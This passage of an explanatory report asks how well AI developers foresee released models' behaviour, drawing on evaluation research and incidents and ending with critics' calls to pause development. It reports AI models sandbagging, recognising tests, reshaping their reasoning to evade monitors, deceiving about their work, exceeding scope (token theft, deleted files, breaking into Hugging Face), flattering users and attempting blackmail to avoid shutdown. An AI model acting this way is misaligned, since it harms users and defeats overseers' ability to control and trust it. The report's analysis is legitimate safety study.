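For prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Overall, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as the simulation. But in the categories that changed substantially, which developers most need to know about before release, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

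The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation software and the real service, which they say they have since addressed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

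The team registered its first predictions before GPT-5.4 came out, but after the release it registered new ones from an improved simulation. It had not yet looked at the results when it did so. After seeing them, it corrected some errors in the comparison figures.

The evidence that replaying conversations can reveal unknown behaviour is weaker. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that their audit would have detected it before release. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real responses from GPT-5.4. Assuming that the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, this rules out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000 responses. A slightly rarer kind could still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion responses.

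Old conversations also cannot show what people will ask a more capable model to do. Researchers outside the company lack recent conversations to replay. When Williams's team used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

Replaying is harder still for agents, whose actions depend on files and services that change. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had another language model imitate the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an employee had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI cautions that its employees use the models differently from the public.

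### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A capability score is a minimum, because testers may not have found the best way to use the model. For example, people learned to get step-by-step reasoning from GPT-3 only after its release. Users can also exceed the score by trying repeatedly. If a model writes a working attack in 1 per cent of attempts, a test that allows one attempt will measure a success rate of 1 per cent. But a user who makes 300 independent attempts, and can check each result automatically, has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

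Simple setup mistakes can also make scores wrong. Nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had configured the test wrongly. Different testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biology tests. One outside group, SecureBio, found both improvements and regressions, while another, Sequitur Research, found large improvements.

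Mowshowitz's best guess is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but the testers may have measured different skills. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when instructed to, so a low score on a dangerous ability is somewhat less reassuring than it was.

Testers can be more thorough by searching automatically for prompts that elicit a behaviour or by finetuning the model to show an ability. Jones and colleagues point out that automatic searches can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice and can still miss real ones if they cover the wrong kind of prompt. New tools also make testing harder, because a developer can repeat its tests whenever it connects the model to a new tool, but programmers who use an API can connect their own.

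### Models that recognise a test

Even a large and varied set of tests could be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

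That experiment measured whether the model could recognise a test when asked. To see whether it thought about testing unprompted, the researchers used software to read its written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in a test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs on alignment tests, but in only 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Results from replayed conversations were much closer to those from real use, within a factor of 2.6 on every measure of awareness.

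OpenAI's newer models have more often shown awareness that they were being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed this awareness 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer severe flags than Sol. In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of good or bad alignment.

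A model that thinks it is in a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. For instance, Astra created fake identities and tried to slip malicious code into open-source projects.

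Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws that showed it was. These results are much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation. But AISI notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their instructions. Clearer instructions reduced the bad behaviour. In one comparison, it fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when the task more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

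Most of these awareness rates count only what a model writes in its reasoning, so they could miss awareness it doesn't write down. This is a growing problem because GPT-6 Astra has much more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. On one set of tasks, it followed instructions to alter that reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to write down incriminating thoughts. The monitor in the coding simulation relied on written reasoning to judge misconduct, so severe flags may have fallen partly because it missed some misconduct.

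### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking with the user.

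In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and preventing it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 gave up less easily than earlier models, and the training that made it more persistent may also have made it more likely to go beyond its instructions, though OpenAI has not established this publicly.

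The case shows that internal tests can find a serious fault in time to keep a model from the public, and that a fault can return after a developer has apparently reduced it. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting limits and less likely to misrepresent its work. The next version did not continue that improvement, and OpenAI's October launch plan suggests that the company had not expected the setback.

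However, this kind of fault was already known. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* had criticised Sol for ignoring users' restrictions and lying, and OpenAI had built several of its tests around such behaviour. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is therefore good evidence that developers can catch a known problem when it gets worse, but weak evidence that they can find one nobody anticipated.

Outsiders have little information for judging how serious the fault was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supported the halt but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. He added that testing agents one at a time cannot always predict how they will behave in groups, because group size can change the outcome. Fazl Barez of the University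 of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the underlying cause.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, OpenAI does not describe the faults as fixed. It reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what it had done. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the previous Astra release, rather than with GPT-6.1, it does not show how much either fault improved after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1.

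OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. That would fit a model that checks its permissions more often, but it doesn't measure how often the model oversteps them. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Similar alignment scores are therefore weaker evidence that the two models will behave similarly in public use.

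## What have released models done that their makers did not foresee?

Users put models into situations that tests before release leave out. For a few of the resulting failures, developers published enough detail to compare their expectations with what happened. In several cases, the system prompt played a part. This is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the company running a chatbot places before each conversation.

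### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft launched its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on GPT-4, as a limited preview in February 2023. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), its staff had been trying to provoke harmful answers from GPT-4 since late summer 2022, and other testers then attacked the finished product. Microsoft's experts also wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, had a chatbot play the user, and used GPT-4 to label the results. The templates could only cover kinds of harm the experts had already thought of.

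In long conversations, Bing grew repetitive and could be provoked into a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, shared disturbing exchanges from a two-hour chat. TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails* notes that Microsoft had not anticipated sessions of that length. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, Microsoft wrote that the problem arose in chats of 15 or more questions. It explained that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought most people would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting.

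Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Chats long enough to go wrong had at least 30 messages (fifteen questions and their answers), so their share was somewhat higher, but still small.

The cap kept users from encountering the behaviour but did not change the model. Microsoft did not explain why a chatbot would answer hostility with hostility. Bowman suspected post-training, but pretraining could plausibly have contributed too, since a model that predicts how an online quarrel continues will usually predict more quarrelling.

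### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI expected users to find the change fairly subtle, but the model began to flatter them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

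Users were complaining by the weekend. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, five days after the rollout began. The problem may have started before that rollout, since Sam Altman, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), blamed "the last couple of" updates.

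Some of the expert testers who talk to each OpenAI model before launch said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because it had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, a decision the company later called wrong. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning for OpenAI to deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

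OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings carry a tenth of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If they carry four tenths, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The change happens when the ratings carry a third of the weight, which a developer could not work out from either signal alone.

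The system prompt may also have contributed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it before and after the rollback and found changes that could have encouraged flattery.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that it had improved "significantly". Four days later it was posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting.

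xAI's account of the cause appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update accidentally brought an old set of instructions back into use. Staff saw bad responses the next morning, and the update had been live for 16 hours when xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. xAI also thanked X users for helping it to identify the problem quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports.

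To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed. It blamed instructions to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human. When a thread already contained hate speech, the instruction to reflect its tone led the model to add more. Microsoft had described much the same weakness in Bing more than two years earlier.

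Musk gave a different explanation in a post on 12 July, reproduced by Maginative (2025). He said he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He had complained similarly about "uncorrected data" in June, according to Axios.

The two explanations are compatible. The old instructions explain the timing, since the same pretrained model had been answering people the day before. But the instructions contained no praise of Hitler, so that must have come from something Grok had learned or from the posts it was answering. Better pretraining data might have made the instructions less harmful, although nobody outside xAI can test this.

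xAI also had reason to expect trouble from careless changes to Grok's setup. In May 2025 Grok had inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change. Grok also said that month that it was "skeptical" of historical figures for the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, as PolitiFact (2025) recounts. Shortly before the July posts, xAI had told the chatbot to assume that some information from the media was biased, a change Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported. What xAI tested beforehand is hard to establish, because at the time it had published no system cards, as The Decoder pointed out.

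### Goblins

OpenAI's models developed a much less harmful habit that took far longer to explain. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, they increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI was already checking for verbal tics because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

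Staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with that setting as without it. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been more evenly spread if the models had merely picked up a fashion from the internet.

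The system prompt for Nerdy called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. The rest came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style, and in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problems that did not.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The company thinks the habit spread partly because later training reused answers the models had written. Training on rewarded answers about goblins made the next batch of answers more likely to mention them. As in emergent misalignment, training in a narrow setting affected behaviour well outside it.

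OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex, its programming agent, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless clearly relevant. People found this instruction, which appeared twice in the published prompt, a few days before the company explained it on 29 April, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

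OpenAI explained the fault about five months after first measuring it. The fault was also unusually easy to measure, because anyone with the responses can count the word "goblin". Overconfident medical advice could have spread in the same way if a reward had slightly favoured it, and it would have been harder to detect.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026. Within days, the technology investor Matt Shumer said GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the software engineer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his production database, which holds the data for a live product. Lemos had defended the model after the first report because he thought the user had given it too many permissions.

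Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* reports OpenAI's finding that the model deleted files without authorisation mostly when people ran Codex with full access to their computers and without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage a program can do. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex engineering team, said the model had tried to make a temporary directory by redefining $HOME, the setting that records where a user's personal files are. In some cases it then deleted the real home directory, which Sottiaux called a good-faith mistake. Clearing out $HOME destroys the user's files if the setting still points to them instead of to the temporary directory.

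OpenAI had foreseen the general problem, warning in the GPT-5.6 system card that the models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming work. Its tests had counted deleting data without approval as a serious violation. In one example from the card, recounted in The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines, and when Sol could not find them, it substituted others. Zvi Mowshowitz based his criticism of Sol's disregard for restrictions on this card, before he had access to the model. Even so, Eric Provencher, an OpenAI employee, said of the deletions that he had "never seen anything like this occur".

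There is little public evidence about how often these deletions happen. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault, because many other things affect such a system's behaviour. OpenAI has since accepted that the deletions happened and should not have. Mediafax reports that experts recommend sandboxes, limited permissions and backups, but gives no date for a lasting fix.

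### Surprises that users welcomed

Users have found valuable abilities as well as faults. In 2020, after OpenAI began letting outsiders use GPT-3, people discovered that it could solve harder problems if they had it write out its reasoning before answering. This helps because a model chooses each token based on the text so far, including text it has just written. A model asked for only the answer to 17 × 24 has to produce it in one go. If it first writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only needs to add those two numbers to get 408.

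This improvement did not require retraining GPT-3. The model had gained the ability in pretraining, and users found the prompts that drew it out. OpenAI had missed what became one of the most useful techniques in the field, and later trained models such as o1 and o3 to reason this way. Users could also find a dangerous ability through prompting.

People also find uses that developers had not planned for. In its first-week review, Microsoft said it "didn't fully envision" people using Bing for social entertainment. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. This change made flattery more dangerous than it would have been in a tool for writing code.

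### How often was broad training data to blame?

The table sorts these cases by cause. "Main" marks the best-supported cause, and "possible" marks one that fits the facts or that somebody has proposed without strong evidence.

| Case | Pretraining data | Post-training | Operator instructions | Users' ingenuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's tone (2023) | Possible | Possible | No evidence | Contributed, through long and provocative chats |
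| GPT-4o's flattery (2025) | No evidence | Main | Possible | No evidence |
| Grok's posts (2025) | Possible | No evidence | Main | Possible, through provocation |
| Goblins (2025–26) | No evidence | Main | Contributed, through the Nerdy prompt | No evidence |
| Sol's deletions (2026) | No evidence | Possible | No evidence | No evidence |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Main source of the ability | Strengthened it later | No evidence | Main route to its discovery |

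Pretraining data is not the best-supported cause of any of the five faults. Post-training explains two of them well. It may also explain Sol's deletions, if training for persistence made the model overstep, as may have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has explained the mistaken command but has not said which stage of training made Sol so likely to run it. Step-by-step reasoning, which was a benefit, is the clearest case of broad data producing something unforeseen.

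These inquiries probably understate the role of pretraining, however. A developer usually starts by asking what changed just before the fault appeared, and GPT-4o's update changed its post-training. That comparison misses anything the old and new versions had in common, even if it affected how both behaved. Developers are also more likely to identify causes that they can switch off, because these are quicker and cheaper to test. xAI could remove a line from a prompt and see the effect almost at once, but to test Musk's theory it would have had to train a new foundation model on different text.

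Pretraining may also explain why Grok 4, which xAI released soon after the antisemitic posts, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a question. The Decoder reports that the programmer Simon Willison thought the most likely explanation was that Grok had learned that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI. If he was right, ordinary facts led to behaviour that nobody intended, and a filter for harmful text would not have removed those facts.

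Developers' choices about rewards and instructions best explain these faults, and developers could have tested those choices more carefully. Broad data contributed to all of these cases in a looser sense, since a model trained only on chess games could not praise Hitler or flatter anyone. But every chatbot is trained on broad data, so that cannot explain why one of them went wrong in a particular week, and documenting the pretraining text more thoroughly would not have prevented the goblins.

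Most of the faults were also of a familiar kind. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy, xAI had already had trouble with a change to Grok, and Sol's system card described unauthorised deletions. These companies failed to foresee that the fault would occur in the particular release, or how serious it would be. The goblins, and to a lesser extent Bing's behaviour in long chats, come closer to the unknown behaviour that critics of release have in mind.

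Some odd behaviour comes from the software that runs a model, rather than from any of the causes in the table. In August and September 2025, Anthropic found that an optimisation in that software occasionally made unlikely tokens too probable in its Claude models. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

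### What the public record leaves out

Six prominent cases cannot show how often released models behave unexpectedly, because journalists write about failures that are offensive, costly or funny, and an update that causes no trouble leaves almost no record. OpenAI has published one of the few available totals. It said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and it withdrew one soon after launch. Even when few problems are reported, the reason can be unclear. GPT-2, for example, may have been too weak to be worth misusing.

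Developers also investigate themselves and choose what to publish. In April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming agent, to three problems, including an instruction about verbosity in the system prompt. InfoQ (2026) reports that users also complained that Claude Code handed work to a cheaper model more often than they expected, a problem Anthropic had not addressed. Users could see this only in detailed logs. One user pointed out that people notice a drop in quality during a conversation, but in automated work it can go unnoticed until several tasks later. Another found the verbosity instructions still in place after Anthropic's announcement.

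Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an incident in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that the field had no standards for when and how to report such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

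Later that month OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misalignment and reported six more incidents, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The incidents involved GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased models, and included fabricated data and concealed mistakes. The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been episodic and less frequent than they should have been. A rise in reported incidents after September 2026 could therefore reflect better reporting as much as worse behaviour.

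Incident databases make the record less dependent on developers. The public AI Incident Database lists more than 1,300 incidents, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports and labels each event as an incident or a hazard. These collections preserve cases that would otherwise be scattered or forgotten, and they can show that a known failure keeps happening. For example, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court cases involving citations invented by AI gained 35 entries in one week.

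Databases built from news reports inherit the weaknesses of those reports. The AI-written summary in the OECD's entry on Sol, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes significant data loss affecting users globally and treats the model's malfunction as the direct cause. But The Indian Express, working from users' posts in the same week, had warned against blaming the model so soon. Someone who counted entries or read only the summaries would miss that uncertainty.

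A count of incidents also does not give a rate. Twenty reports of deleted files would mean that one user in 50 was affected if 1,000 people had run Codex with full access, and one in 50,000 if a million had. OpenAI can find out how many people used that setting, but others can't calculate the rate until it publishes the number.

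## What is the case against releasing more capable models?

Critics of release argue that developers cannot fully foresee how a new model will behave, and that release exposes millions of people to whatever the developers missed. This argument does not depend on most released models having gone badly wrong. Critics also argue that some of the resulting harm is permanent, that many of the people at risk never agreed to the risk, and that competition pushes companies to release models early. Few critics give all of these points equal weight, and critics disagree about whether to stop the release of new models, stop their training, or just end the companies' freedom to decide for themselves.

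### How much of the case depends on broad data?

The claim that developers cannot foresee a model's behaviour rests most directly on the argument from broad data, but the record of released models also supports it. Post-training explains GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins better than pretraining does, and OpenAI still did not anticipate either. Someone can therefore doubt that broad data causes most surprises and still accept that developers keep being surprised. Broad data mainly widens the range of things that could go wrong.

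When a model is widely used, even a rare fault can harm many people. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when GPT-4o began to flatter them. If the flattery had led one user in 100,000 to make a ruinous decision, that would have been 5,000 people. Release also gives access to people who deliberately search for faults, and companies build one model into many products, so a single fault can appear in all of them. These risks would exist whatever text the model had learned from.

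Some harm is easy to stop. Microsoft capped the length of Bing's conversations within two weeks, and most users never saw the problem. But a company cannot recall published weights, or instructions that somebody has already used to make a weapon. The argument about permanent harm is therefore strongest for open weights and for abilities that can cause such harm with a single successful use.

Another objection is that capable models can put people at risk without their consent. A programmer who gives an AI agent full access to a computer has accepted some risk, but the owner of a website that the agent attacks has not. People could object even if they knew all of a model's dangers, as they do to a factory that pollutes a river. Broad training data makes the objection harder to answer, because a company cannot ask people to accept risks that it cannot list. The objection also applies to unreleased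 models. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a benchmark.

Competition gives companies a reason to cut testing short. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He thinks the companies that are behind have even stronger incentives to ignore safety concerns. OpenAI resisted this pressure, giving up a launch just before its developer conference. But one company's restraint does little for the public if a rival soon releases a similar model, which is a good argument for rules that bind all companies.

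The case against release relies on the breadth of training data only for the claim that developers cannot foresee everything a model might do, and that claim also has other support. It matters because developers who could list everything a model might do could fix the serious faults before release. A developer therefore has grounds to withhold a model only if it knows of a serious fault it cannot fix, or if there is good reason to expect one that nobody has found.

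### Calls to pause or end development

The best-known statement of the critics' case is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories warned of a race to build systems that "not even their creators" could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked all AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that AI systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm caused by AI.

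Under the letter's proposal, GPT-4 would have stayed in public use, but companies would not have trained successors, even for internal use. The letter's standard of proof would be very hard to meet, because testers can never rule out every unseen failure. A company held to that standard might never release another frontier model.

By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Connor Leahy, who had earlier dropped his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2. Elon Musk also signed, though his company xAI later built Grok. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledges that not every signatory fully agreed with the letter, and that people had maliciously added false names before the institute improved its checks. The total is better evidence of widespread unease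 than of support for each demand.

Someone could also accept the letter's reasoning and ask only for a pause on public release. Research would continue, and the public would not be exposed to new models through ordinary use, but a model that escaped its developer's systems could still do harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of engineering them. Training can produce a useful system without anyone understanding how it works.

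Yudkowsky and Soares add that training rewards outward behaviour and shapes a system's inner drives only indirectly. They compare this to evolution. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but their descendants inherited a taste for sugar, which people now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy. Similarly, an AI system trained to win people's approval might one day find that drugging them is the best way to get it. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they conclude that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, a system that far surpasses human intelligence, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

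That conclusion goes well beyond the available evidence. Training can produce tendencies that nobody intended, as emergent misalignment shows, but this does not show that those tendencies would be lethal or that developers cannot shape them. Unlike evolution, developers can test a model and train it differently, as Tice and colleagues did with documents about well-behaved AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect good behaviour in training to break down once a system has much more power, and experiments on weaker models cannot settle whether they are right.

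Public release hardly matters to the book's argument, because a superintelligence would be just as dangerous inside a company. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on its website, suggests halting production of specialised AI chips, inspecting large data centres and making some AI research illegal. It argues that governments could find the data centres as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips, because facilities of that size use as much power as a small city. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, so the plan becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

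Under the plan, companies could keep running existing systems of low capability on monitored chips, so the public might keep some of its current chatbots while work on their successors ended. Yudkowsky and Soares describe these measures as a first draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides the full text of a possible treaty and proposes stages for reaching it, but acknowledges that governments will not adopt it tomorrow. According to The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty.

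### Refusing individual releases

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) relies less on unknown dangers. It followed reports from two developers that their models were close to limits the companies had set for themselves. In testing, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people who seemed about to shut it down. It also substantially increased some risks related to acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic judged that these were not major new risks but added stronger safeguards anyway. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

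The five researchers want governments, academics and civil society to help decide when a risk becomes intolerable. They recommend thresholds in eight areas, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. A company whose model crossed a threshold would have to reduce the risk or withhold the model. They also recommend a margin of safety. For example, if a success rate of 50 per cent on some dangerous task would be intolerable, and tests can understate that rate by 15 percentage points, a score of 35 per cent should be enough to stop the release.

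Thresholds work best for dangers that people have already identified, and they could miss an ability outside the chosen areas. Newman and colleagues accept that nobody can anticipate every form these risks might take. They also point out that bias and discrimination keep appearing in AI systems despite years of attention, so foreseeing a problem does not guarantee that anyone will solve it.

### Critics who distrust talk of emergence

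Some critics think that fascination with unpredictable new abilities mostly benefits the companies that build the models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2023 that the excitement and the fear, including the fear expressed in the open letter, made large models seem like a scientific turning point. It was more concerned about discrimination, weak privacy and security, environmental damage, and the power of the few companies that could afford to build such models.

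The institute drew on Bender and colleagues' 2021 paper, which called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches words together without reference to their meaning. That description is hard to reconcile with models that now help produce new mathematical proofs. The other objections do not depend on the description, because a model can reason well and still treat people unfairly or concentrate power.

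Critics of release think a developer who cannot predict a model's uses should hold it back. They have good reason to be wary of arguments from unpredictability, because companies can also use them to oppose liability. In September 2022 ten industry associations opposed making developers of general-purpose models legally liable for harm. Their main example was a lone programmer who could not predict or control what others would do with an open-source tool for reading documents.

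AI Now replied that developers choose the data and design, and that these choices determine many of the harms that follow. It wanted developers to document their choices and regulators to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and intellectual property without waiting for new ones. This part of the critics' case does not depend on models having abilities that are hard to predict, and is if anything stronger when the harm was foreseeable.

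### Doubts inside the companies

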